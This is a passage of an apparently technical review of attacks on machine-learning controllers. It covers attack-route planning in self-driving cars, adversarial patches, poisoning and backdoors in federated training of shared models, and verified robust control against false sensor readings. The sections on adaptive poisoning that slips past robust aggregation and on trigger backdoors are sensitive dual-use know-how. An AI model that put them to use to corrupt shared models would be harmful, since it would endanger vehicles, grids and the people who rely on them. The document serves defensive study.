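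The ranking is the same if the attacker keeps trying after a failure. A step that succeeds with probability 0.5 then takes two attempts on average, and one that succeeds with probability 0.8 takes 1.25.

| Route | Chance in two steps | Average number of steps | Discounted value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decelerating, before hardening | 0.40 | 3.25 | 0.72 |
| Decelerating, after hardening | 0.10 | 7 | 0.53 |
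| Parking | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.60 |

The last column is what the Markov decision process maximises. To compute it, a program works backward from the target, which has a value of 1. Before hardening, the value V of the decelerating state satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V)

so V is about 0.88. The same calculation for lane keeping gives 0.72 if the attacker aims for decelerating and 0.60 if the attacker aims for parking. The best action in lane keeping therefore depends on models that the car may not even be using yet. Choi and colleagues make this point in general terms, although they write that the attacker favours the route with the smaller α. By their own formula, the larger α is more attractive.

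A test of the hardened models alone would show a 75% fall in the attacker's success rate. For the whole car, the attacker's best chance in two steps fell by only 62.5%, from 0.40 to 0.15, and even perfect protection of the decelerating step would leave that chance at 0.15. Defenders should therefore recalculate the attacker's best route through the whole system after each improvement.

They can also use the calculation to choose what to harden next. Halving the attacker's chance in the parking state would reduce the best route's chance of success only to 0.10, because the attacker would switch back to the decelerating route. Halving both chances in lane keeping, where both routes start, would reduce it to 0.075.

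Sometimes the car's normal behaviour is the weakness. If a decelerating car stops by itself 30% of the time, the hardened step still succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The whole route then succeeds with probability 0.22, and the attacker has no reason to switch routes. Changing the rules for when a decelerating car stops might help more than further hardening. Choi and colleagues leave the redesign of the states to future work.

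### What the method leaves out

The paper describes work in progress, with example configurations and a software package for computing policies, but no experiment on a vehicle or in a driving simulator. The user has to supply the success probabilities, which real attackers and defenders would rarely know accurately.

In the model, an attempt either triggers the intended action or changes nothing. A real attack can also trigger an unintended action, such as when a false obstacle makes the car swerve instead of slowing down. The model also gives each attempt a fixed chance of success in each state, although an attacker who can see the current scene could wait for a better moment. The simple reward includes no penalty for detection, so an attacker who fails repeatedly loses only time.

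### Tests with complete driving software

Experiments on complete driving systems support the advice to measure the whole system, but also show that one success rate per state is too simple. For example, the 2023 study *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* simulated a car that combined an object detector with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a standard controller. The attacks used printed patches to hide stop signs from YOLO, a common family of object detectors.

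| Attack | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Car failed to stop at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 at 25 mph, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v2 at 25 mph, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 at 35 mph, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 at 35 mph, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

The critical distances are those at which the car can detect the sign and still brake in time. The original attacks worked mostly when the sign was far away, so the car detected it later and stopped. The redesigned attacks targeted the critical distances. The last column covers only ten runs per row, but a change from no violations to ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance.

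The redesigned attack's violation rate on YOLO v5 also rose with speed, from 0% at 25 mph to 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, because a slower car can brake later. The car was in the same driving state each time, so a single α for that state would be wrong for at least two of the three speeds.

A tracker's memory causes a similar problem. The study took one tracker setting from Apollo, which drops an object after six missed frames in a row, and another from a research paper, which waits for 40. If an attack hid the sign in 90% of frames, independently each time, the probability of hiding it throughout a given run of six frames would be 0.53, compared with 0.015 for a run of 40.

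Some cars on sale remember signs for even longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. The attacks worked every time in two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues think a major reason for the low rate may be that many of these systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it.

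With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to fake one needs to succeed only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and each attempt to hide it has a 90% chance of success, the sign has about a 35% chance of staying hidden throughout. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected each time has about a 65% chance of being detected at least once.

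Adding the tracker's memory, the speed and the distance to the description of each state would solve this in principle. But six driving states, 41 possible counts of missed frames, ten speed bands and 20 distance bands make 49,200 combinations. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) warns that such models grow explosively in systems with many components. A computer could solve a model with 49,200 states, but finding realistic success probabilities for all of them would be much harder.

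### When the rest of the car corrects the model

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches in the scenes of CARLA, a driving simulator. They attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition without changing the programs' code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three.

Patches designed to steer a car off course caused errors in the models' output, but the cars stayed on course. In the program TCP, a rule compares the model's planned path with the GPS route and takes over the steering if they differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules, the same patches made the car leave its lane. In another program, NEAT, the attack failed even without the rules, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands.

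Choi and colleagues define α as the chance of changing the car's *action*, so α must account for such safeguards. A success rate measured on the model alone would overstate the risk of a steering attack on TCP or NEAT. The stopping attacks are closer to the two-route example, but each patch reached the target by fooling a single model, so the attacker didn't need to plan a route through several states.

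Other errors do get past the rest of the software. *ControlLoc* (2024) describes an attack that misleads the tracker about another vehicle's position, as the falsified data from other cars does. In simulations with the full Apollo software, the attack caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of runs on average, and neither happened without it. In *AD²*, attacks on the cameras cut the driving scores of two programs by up to 99%, although the other sensors kept working normally.

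### Finding the dangerous moments

The best evidence for modelling the whole system comes from a study of accidental faults. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. They injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none caused a safety hazard, because the software recalculated its commands many times a second and smoothed out brief errors.

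They then built a probabilistic model of how an error spreads from one part of the software to the next and how it affects the car's distance from other vehicles. With this model, they identified 561 of 98,400 possible faults as critical in less than four hours. Simulating all 98,400 would have taken 615 days. In tests, 460 of the 561 (82%) caused hazards.

Those 460 faults occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one, another car changed lanes and cut the safety margin from 20 m to 2 m, and a false acceleration command at that moment led to a crash. An attacker who could recognise such scenes would succeed much more often than the average rate suggests, and random testing would falsely reassure a defender.

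*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) compares component tests with drives in a full-size car on a public street in Germany. The study used 72 kinds of camera and lidar disturbance, such as simulated rain and sensor noise, but excluded those that took too long to compute from the road tests. For the camera-based system, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded images and failure rate on the road was 0.56, but none of the five worst cases in the recordings was among the five worst on the road.

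The lidar results were similarly surprising. Randomly removing lidar points left an average of 74% of the original detections, yet the car completed the route at the strongest setting. Adding impulse noise preserved 96% of detections, but the car failed at all three strengths. The researchers saw detected vehicles briefly disappear and reappear, which an average detection rate can hide. These disturbances were not attacks. The tests used one car on a 450 m street at 20 km/h, so the ranking of disturbances may not apply elsewhere.

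### Attacks in sequence

Real driving software switches methods according to the situation, as Choi and colleagues assume. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, points out that Apollo uses its neural network to predict another car's path only when that car is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on lane information. An attack on the neural network would therefore fail on most well-marked roads unless the attacker could first create a situation in which Apollo uses it.

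The survey proposes attacks that combine several falsifications over time, for example to keep a car stuck at a junction. Its own experiments are simpler. In one, Zhang and colleagues alternately labelled a nearby vehicle as a car and a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker dropped the vehicle's history, and the prediction program stopped forecasting its path. One error spread through several parts of the software, but the experiment used recorded data and had no car that could react. None of the experiments described here tested a policy that moves a car through several driving states, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain from the extra planning.

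## Sites that train a shared model by exchanging updates

If many cars, airlines or oilfields train a model together, an attacker who corrupts the training can affect all of them, whereas an attack on one car's software affects only that car. *Federated learning* is a common way to train such a model without pooling anyone's data.

### Training without pooling the data

Training runs in rounds of three steps:

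1. A server sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model further on its own data and sends back an *update*, the list of changes to the model's parameters.
3. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and applies the result to the model.

Operators keep their data local for different reasons. For oilfields, *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) cites limited bandwidth, data-sovereignty rules and the sensitivity of operational traffic. *Federated Spatiotemporal Graph Learning for Passive Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) adds privacy, firewalls and unreliable connections. Airlines treat their engine readings as competitive intelligence, according to *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026).

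Training a shared model can greatly improve detection. Aljumaily and colleagues used public industrial traffic to simulate ten oilfield sites that train an intrusion detector together. The detector classifies traffic as normal or as one of 14 types of attack. Its F1 score, averaged over all 15 classes, was 0.536 when sites trained alone and 0.706 when they trained together, close to the 0.716 it reached when trained on pooled data. The gain came mainly from attacks that a single site had rarely seen.

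The server receives each site's update but not the traffic records behind it. In this case an update is a list of 2,319 numbers, which do not show whether the site trained on true records, falsified ones or none at all. Message signing does not help, because a malicious site is an insider and can validly sign its own updates.

Unprotected updates can reveal information about a site's data. Aljumaily and colleagues used them to estimate each site's mix of traffic types, with a rank correlation of 0.81. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by showing the server only the total of all updates, but it also hides the evidence of poisoning.

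### What averaging does with one false update

Suppose five sites send the changes 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −8 for one parameter. The average is −0.8, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the changes from the four honest sites. An attacker who knows the honest values can produce any average. Sending −19, for example, makes it −3.

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates. It adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest total.

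| Rule | Result for the five updates | False sites tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.8 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one at each end | 0.97 | As many as it drops at each end |
| Krum | 1.0 | f out of at least 2f + 3 |

The number of neighbours Krum counts for each update limits how many attackers it can tolerate. With n sites and f expected attackers, it counts n − f − 2 neighbours. With five sites and f = 2, it counts only one, so if two attackers send identical updates, the distance between them is zero and Krum adopts their update. Its guarantee against two attackers therefore requires at least seven sites.

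Mitra and colleagues tested these limits with simulated airlines that jointly train a model to predict how many flight cycles remain before an engine fails. Each attacker multiplied its update by −10. The table shows the typical prediction error in cycles, averaged over five runs.

| Airlines | Attackers | Average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
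| 4 | 1 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |

The trimmed mean dropped only the highest and lowest values, so it failed against two attackers. The median failed when half the airlines were malicious and partly recovered when four of six were honest. Krum did best under attack, even with fewer airlines than its guarantee requires, but it was the least accurate rule when nobody attacked.

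### Honest sites that look like attackers

These rules work best when honest sites send similar updates. In the four-airline test, two airlines had engines with one type of fault and two had engines with two types. With one attacker, Krum's error was about 19 cycles in four runs and about 41 in the fifth, when it selected the update from an honest airline whose model worked poorly for the others.

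On the oilfield data, Aljumaily and colleagues tried multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that are closest to the others. With no attacker present, it accepted 93.5% of the updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 40.7% from the least typical third. Those sites had seen the rare attacks, so excluding their updates removes much of the reason for training together.

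PVBRF-ID is designed to check updates without exposing them. Each site splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to two separate servers. The servers jointly compare the update's size and direction with a reference update computed from a small trusted dataset, and reveal only whether it passed. The method accepted 33.7% of updates from the unusual sites when the size limit was 1.5 times the reference, and 99.6% when it was 3.5 times.

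A looser limit also lets an attacker's updates change the model more. In the last column below, three of the ten sites sent updates designed to stay just inside PVBRF-ID's limits. All of these updates passed the check, so the method could protect the model only by limiting how much each one changed it. The version shown also shrinks large updates after accepting them.

| Rule | F1, no attack | F1, two sites reverse and enlarge updates | F1, three sites adapt |
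|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 |

The last column makes multi-Krum look more robust than it is, because the attackers did not adapt to it. PVBRF-ID also needs about 19 times as much communication as plain averaging, which could rule it out for a remote wellhead on a satellite link. It loses its privacy if the two servers collude.

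The trusted dataset was essential. When the servers instead used the previous round's combined update as the reference, two adaptive attackers gradually steered that reference. The servers then rejected 85% of honest updates, and the F1 score fell to 0.012. The water plant's retraining detector had the same weakness.

### Small changes that pass the rules

An attacker can exploit the variation among honest updates. Suppose five honest sites send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0, and two attackers both send 0.6. The median, Krum and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end are all designed to tolerate two attackers in seven. Here the median and the trimmed mean both give 0.8, and Krum selects 0.6. The plain average is 0.89, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0 than any of them.

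No rule based only on these numbers can reject 0.6, because an honest site also sent it. For a single parameter, the attack only slows learning. But the attackers can push some parameters down and others up in every round. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a published attack of this kind, "a little is enough", whose small changes accumulate over time.

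Attackers can also work together by splitting one harmful change into several updates that each look harmless. *Poster* (2026) describes vehicles doing this in fleets that jointly train a model to predict traffic. The attack distorts the longer-range predictions that the car's planner uses but leaves the short-range ones intact, so a test of the next predicted step would miss it.

### Errors that appear only on a chosen input

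Attacks that multiply updates by −10 ruin the whole model, so an ordinary accuracy test detects them. A backdoor planted through updates barely changes normal performance and causes an error only when the attacker's trigger appears.

In the airline study, the trigger was an unusually low temperature at the compressor outlet in the most recent flight cycle. One malicious airline added it to 30% of its training samples and labelled those engines healthy. With plain averaging, the shared model then classified 94.9% of engines close to failure as not faulty when the trigger was present. The model's error on normal data was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 without the attack. Mitra and colleagues did not check whether a real engine's sensor could plausibly produce such a reading.

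The oilfield study planted a trigger that made attack traffic look normal. The two studies disagree about which rule protects best:

| Test | Average | Trimmed mean | Krum or multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four airlines, one attacker | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Six airlines, one attacker | 45.8% | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| Ten oilfield sites, two attackers | 100% | 5.4% | 40.1% |

The percentages measure how often the trigger worked. The trimmed mean probably did better on the oilfield data because it dropped three values at each end, more than the number of attackers. Multi-Krum combines several updates, so it can include a poisoned one, and its results varied widely from run to run. PVBRF-ID did not stop the trigger at all, since the poisoned updates were small and pointed in roughly the right direction. Shrinking updates, adding noise and capping each parameter's change together cut the success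 rate to 15%, but also lowered the F1 score from 0.708 to 0.680.

Mitra and colleagues recommend testing models on triggered inputs as well as clean ones, which works only if the defender can guess the trigger. They also let each airline keep its own final layers and share only the rest of the model. This recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to differences between honest airlines, but on its own gave no protection against the trigger. Combined with Krum, it reduced the trigger's success rate to 2.8%.

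An attacker can also target one class of input without a trigger. In *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), vehicles jointly train a camera model to classify road surfaces, and malicious vehicles relabel their images, such as from "uneven" to "smooth". With plain averaging of the vehicles' updates, the attack raised the share of targeted images that received the attacker's label from 8.1% to 29.4% for one of the networks tested on road unevenness. The paper's defence reduced the share to 8.0%.

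That defence examines the parameters most closely connected to the two confused labels, where false labels leave a clearer trace than in the whole update. It also rates each vehicle, lowers the rating after suspicious updates, excludes vehicles whose rating gets too low, and then removes their earlier contributions from the model. Removing these contributions matters because excluding an attacker does not undo past damage. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a backdoor designed to keep working after the attackers have stopped participating.

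### From poisoned updates to collisions

Zhang and colleagues measured a physical effect, but only in simulation. Ten agents jointly trained a controller that sets a car's acceleration to avoid collisions with the vehicles ahead and behind. The simulated traffic was based on drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore. Two of the ten agents sent poisoned updates. The researchers then tested the finished controller in more than 50,000 scenarios, excluding those where a collision was unavoidable.

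| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trim | 15.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 100% |
| MinMax | 12.7% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive | 14.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 13.7% |

The percentages are the shares of scenarios without a collision. Two attackers in ten is well within the theoretical limits of the median and Krum, yet every rule failed against at least two of the attacks. A robust rule keeps the result near the honest updates, but this helps little if those updates are far apart. According to Zhang and colleagues, they vary more here than in ordinary federated learning because each agent learns from its own changing traffic.

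An agent that trained alone avoided collisions in 89.5% of scenarios, so under attack a car would have been much safer without the shared model. A fleet operator could keep a locally trained controller and compare each new shared one with it in simulation before installing the update. This would easily catch a fall from 89% to 15%, but a model with a hidden trigger would still pass unless the test scenarios happened to include that trigger.

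SecApp, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, discards updates that differ from the majority, then picks a central one and keeps only those close to it. It sets the distance limit using past updates. The controller had no collisions under any of the attacks above, even with up to 40% malicious agents. This result depends on a well-chosen limit. When the researchers made it 100 times looser, one attack cut the collision-free share to 18.5%. The test also covers only one task, keeping a safe distance on a motorway, and almost every result in the main comparison is either 100% or at most 15%. The controllers seem to have either learned to brake or not, so the results are weak evidence about subtler damage.

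### Studies that stop at the model

Most other experiments end before the model's output affects anything physical. The oilfield study measures how well the detector classifies traffic but does not simulate what an undetected attack would do to a well. The airline study measures prediction errors but does not model which engines would stay in service as a result.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) simulate four microgrids that share part of a learned controller. The controller moves power and can disconnect a microgrid from its neighbours. They report voltages and lost load when an attacker falsifies meter readings. For poisoned updates, they report only that their rule for combining updates reduced the error in the combined update by 98.6% compared with averaging. The poisoned updates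 were also easy to recognise, because they deviated from the honest reference by 22 to 131 times the normal size of an update.

The rule for combining updates gives more weight to microgrids whose controllers earn high rewards and raise few false alarms. Each microgrid calculates these scores itself and sends them with its update, so a malicious one could falsely report good scores.

Two studies from 2025 report operational effects of attacks, but neither shows that poisoned model updates caused them. In *Adaptive Federated Learning to Optimize Integrated Flows in Cyber-Physical Data Centers*, the shared model collapsed when one data centre reversed and enlarged its model parameters, but the reported effects on cost and power balance come from a separate test with false operating data. *PHANTOM* simulated electric-car charging under a jointly trained model and found disturbed voltages and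 less stable grid frequency when an attacker falsified signals during operation, without interfering with training.

Load forecasting is an obvious target because household meters are numerous and hard to supervise. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) considers malicious meters that alter their training data or send coordinated false updates. Some newer work addresses other problems. Rahman and Moriano (2025), in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, adapt the shared model to households with very different consumption, and *SecFD-FL* (2026) protects charging stations' data from a curious server.

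Even a small loss of accuracy can make a forecast unsafe. In the blackout simulations by Chao and colleagues, an error of less than 1% could make a restoration plan fail. A poisoned forecasting model could therefore score almost as well as a clean one and still be wrong in the few hours when the grid has no margin.

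## Training and checking a controller to tolerate false inputs

Most of the defences described so far try to detect false data or keep them out. Engineers can also build a controller that keeps working when some of its inputs are false. They can train it on false readings, prove a limit on the harm that false readings can do, or install more sensors than the controller needs. The first two methods assume that every false reading is close to the true one. The third allows errors of any size but assumes that most sensors give true readings.

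### A drone with two readings

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wendl, Koller and colleagues tested learned controllers on several small simulated machines. The simplest is a 50-gram drone that moves only up and down. Its controller receives two numbers, the altitude relative to a target and the vertical speed, and returns a command a between −1 and 1 that sets the thrust. The drone's acceleration, in metres per second squared, is

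acceleration = 10(a + 1) − 9.81

The drone has no thrust and falls freely at a = −1, hovers when a is just below zero, and accelerates upward at about 10.2 m/s² at a = 1. It starts up to 4 m from the target and has three seconds to settle there.

The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. It learns by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*) in a Markov decision process, like the one used to plan attacks on a car, and earns more reward the closer the drone stays to the target. At every step, an attacker may shift each reading by up to ε. In training, ε was 0.1, which means 10 cm of altitude and 0.1 m/s of speed. The aim is to find the controller with the best worst case:

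max over controllers of (min over permitted attacks of the total reward)

The attacker can falsify both readings at every step, but never by more than ε.

### Training against false readings

In *adversarial training*, the controller learns its task while a program feeds it harmful false readings. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is difficult to choose how strong these attacks should be because errors compound. Attacks that are too strong make the task impossible, so the controller learns nothing useful, while attacks that are too weak give it little protection.

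Another method takes less computation and generates no attacks. At each training step, a program estimates how much any permitted false reading could change the controller's choice of action, and penalizes large changes. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) added this penalty to WocaR-RL, an existing method that steers the controller toward actions with good worst-case outcomes. They measured the effect on three simulated walking and running robots, which are much more complex than the drone.

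| Robot | Permitted error | Normal reward, without penalty | Normal reward, with penalty | Reward under worst attack, without | Reward under worst attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,666 | 4,786 | −89 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,317 | 3,147 | 596 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 6,403 | 4,800 | 185 | 4,444 |

The penalty reduced the normal reward by 16%, 5% and 25% across the three tasks. Under attack, HalfCheetah and Walker2d kept more than 90% of this reduced reward, but Hopper still lost almost two thirds of it. The comparison doesn't include an undefended controller, so it doesn't show the full loss of reward from making a controller robust.

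The effect on normal reward also varies with the method. When Andam and colleagues added the same penalty to Radial, another defence, HalfCheetah's normal reward rose from 4,054 to 5,272, and its reward under attack rose from 4,028 to 4,614. Some of this gain may be luck, since they trained many controllers with each method and reported the one that did best under attack.

Demanding too much robustness can make a controller perform worse under attack. Andam and colleagues also developed methods that adjust the penalty's weight during training to keep the estimated loss under attack below a chosen share of the normal reward. With one of these methods, a HalfCheetah controller scored 4,680 under one family of attacks when the permitted loss was 20%, but only 888 when it was 10%.

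### Attackers who adapt to the defence

These rewards are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. Andam and colleagues used machine learning to train attackers separately for each finished controller. Each controller faced 2,328 attackers from three families of attack, which took 1,382 processor-hours. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

The variety of attackers used in testing matters as much as their number. One of the new methods earned a reward of 3,108 on Walker2d against the strongest attacker from one family, but 1,603 against the strongest from another. Testing against only the first family would have made the worst-case reward look almost twice as high as it was.

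*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that some early robust controllers could not withstand stronger attacks, and that researchers responded by alternately training the controller and a learned attacker. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes later attacks that defeated supposedly robust controllers, including one that coordinates its false readings over time.

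Keeping the controller secret is not enough either. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker trains a substitute controller on recordings of a robot's behaviour, uses it to find harmful readings, and then feeds those readings to the real robot. A penalty like the one above reduced the harm but could lower reward in normal operation, while adversarial training protected the robots inconsistently.

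All 2,328 attackers also stayed within the permitted error, so a controller that withstands them all may still fail when a reading is wrong by twice that limit.

### Proving a limit on the harm

A proof can cover every permitted attack, including ones nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the attacks tried. The first step is to bound how far a false reading can change the controller's action. The next is to calculate which states the plant can reach within that bound.

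Suppose a unit of input error changes a controller's action by at most 4. An error of 0.1 then changes the action by at most 0.4. If the plant, with its controller, halves any deviation at each step, then

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + e

where e is the effect of the false reading, between −0.4 and 0.4. Starting from zero, the deviation can reach 0.4 after one step, 0.6 after two and 0.7 after three. It never exceeds

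0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8

This limit holds for any errors the attacker chooses, as long as each stays within 0.1. If the plant is safe up to a deviation of 2, the controller can tolerate errors of up to 0.25. An attacker who can shift the reading by 1 could cause a deviation of 8, which the proof for errors up to 0.1 does not rule out.

The same calculation shows why a controller can sometimes be made more robust without slowing it down. In the water tank, the controller with K = −0.5 halves any excess at each step. With K = −1.5, an excess of 8 cm becomes −4, then 2, then −1, so the deviation shrinks just as fast. But with reading errors of up to 1 cm, the first controller lets the level deviate by at most 1 cm in the long run, and the second by up to 3 cm, because it reacts three times as strongly to each false reading.

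### Bounding a neural network

For a neural network, the hard part is finding the limit on the action. The obvious method passes a range of inputs through the network one neuron at a time. Take a tiny network with the output

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and an input that is truly 2 but may be wrong by 0.1. The first term lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1, so the output must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. This is correct but loose, because the output is in fact exactly 1 for every input in the range. The method has ignored the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

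Splitting the input range at 2 and bounding each half separately narrows the result to between 0.9 and 1.1. *Branch and bound* repeats such splits until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out. Other methods track shared inputs, which gives the exact answer in this example but takes more memory.

The bounds on the action then give bounds on the next state, which become the input range for the next step. Any looseness in the bounds carries over to later steps, so a proof can fail even when the controller is safe, because the computed range of states has grown too wide.

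Wendl and colleagues used this kind of calculation during training. Their method passes the whole range of permitted readings through the network and penalises the size of the resulting range of actions. The proofs then succeeded for errors up to nine times larger than with other training methods. For the drone, they still succeeded at an error of 0.15, above the 0.1 used in training.

The new controllers were also much quicker to check. The times below are for a robot with four state variables that must drive around an obstacle.

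| Checking tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on ranges |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Could not verify | 1,903 s |

The most cautious version of the drone controller was the hardest to disturb, but the drone flew more slowly and reached its target later. With small errors or none, this version could do worse than a standard controller.

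Wendl and colleagues also tried to prove limits on the harm that attacks could do to adversarially trained controllers. These controllers did better than standard ones under the attacks they had trained on, but their provable worst case was no better. Wendl and colleagues conclude that such training helps only against the attack used in it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the proven limits may be loose. The true worst case lies between the harm caused by the best known attack and the proven limit.

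Adversarial training can also be combined with proof. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) search for cases that break the property they want to prove, train the controller on those cases and then attempt the proof. They certified regions up to 78 times larger than those from a matrix-inequality method they derived for comparison. Their proofs allow for outside disturbances and some errors in the plant model. The drone proof, however, assumes an exact model, so it might not hold for a real drone that is heavier than the simulated one.

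### Proofs with no time limit

The drone proof covers only three seconds of flight. To cover unlimited time, control engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. In the scalar example, the size of the deviation, |x|, meets the first two conditions but is certain to fall only when it is above 0.8, because the next deviation can be as large as 0.5|x| + 0.4. The deviation therefore keeps shrinking until it is close to 0.8, but may never reach zero.

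In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train one neural network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function. They divide the possible states into cells and use a solver to check that the function falls everywhere in each cell. They leave out a small area around the target, where the fall is too slight to check numerically. Their controller receives true readings, so tolerating false ones would need an extra allowance like the 0.4 above.

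### How large the verified systems are

Verified systems are still small. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard tests of systems with two to 12 state variables. In four of the tests, the system does not meet its requirements. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved that the requirements were met in six of the other eight, on systems with up to six state variables. No tool could verify a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle.

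Training for robustness also shortened verification in one of the tests, a navigation task. CORA took 265 seconds to verify the standard controller and 7 seconds to verify the one trained to be robust.

Other studies analyze systems of a similar size. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds the reachable states of a quadrotor with six state variables, using a linear model of its motion and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and verified a region of states, all in less than ten minutes. They proved that flight paths within that region converge, which is a different guarantee from tolerating false readings.

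Splitting makes checking much harder as the number of variables grows. Cutting each variable's range into ten gives 100 pieces for two variables and a trillion for 12. Good tools split only where it helps, but *Hyperlyve* (2026) notes that a complete search often takes too much computation for complex systems with many variables. Wendl and colleagues knew of no tool that could compute the reachable states of Hopper, so the evidence for the walking robots comes only from tests. A driving model that works from camera images is even harder to check, since a one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers.

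### More sensors than the controller needs

The third method allows for false readings of any size. Suppose five altimeters measure the drone's altitude, which is 10 m. Three give genuine readings of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 m, and an attacker makes the other two show 50 m. The average is 26 m, but the median is 10.1 m. The median always lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings when two of the five sensors are false, but an attacker who controls three can set it to any value.

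Sensors often measure different quantities, and then counting them is not enough. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the general condition for linear plants. The plant's state changes according to the matrix A, and the matrix C gives the readings that each state produces. A receiver can recover the true state from T successive sets of readings, despite any q false sensors, exactly when

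|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z other than zero

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp lists the sensors whose readings would differ between them. For any two different starting states, more than 2q sensors must therefore give different readings at some point during the T steps. If only 2q do, an attacker who controls q of them can make the wrong state look as plausible as the right one.

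Suppose the drone has three altimeters and two speed sensors. While it hovers at the target, an attacker makes two altimeters show 5 m. The third shows 0, and both speed sensors correctly show that the drone is still, as they would at either height. The simplest explanation is that the drone is at 5 m and the third altimeter is false, so the receiver gets the altitude wrong. Only the three altimeters respond to a difference in height, so the receiver can correct one false altimeter but not two.

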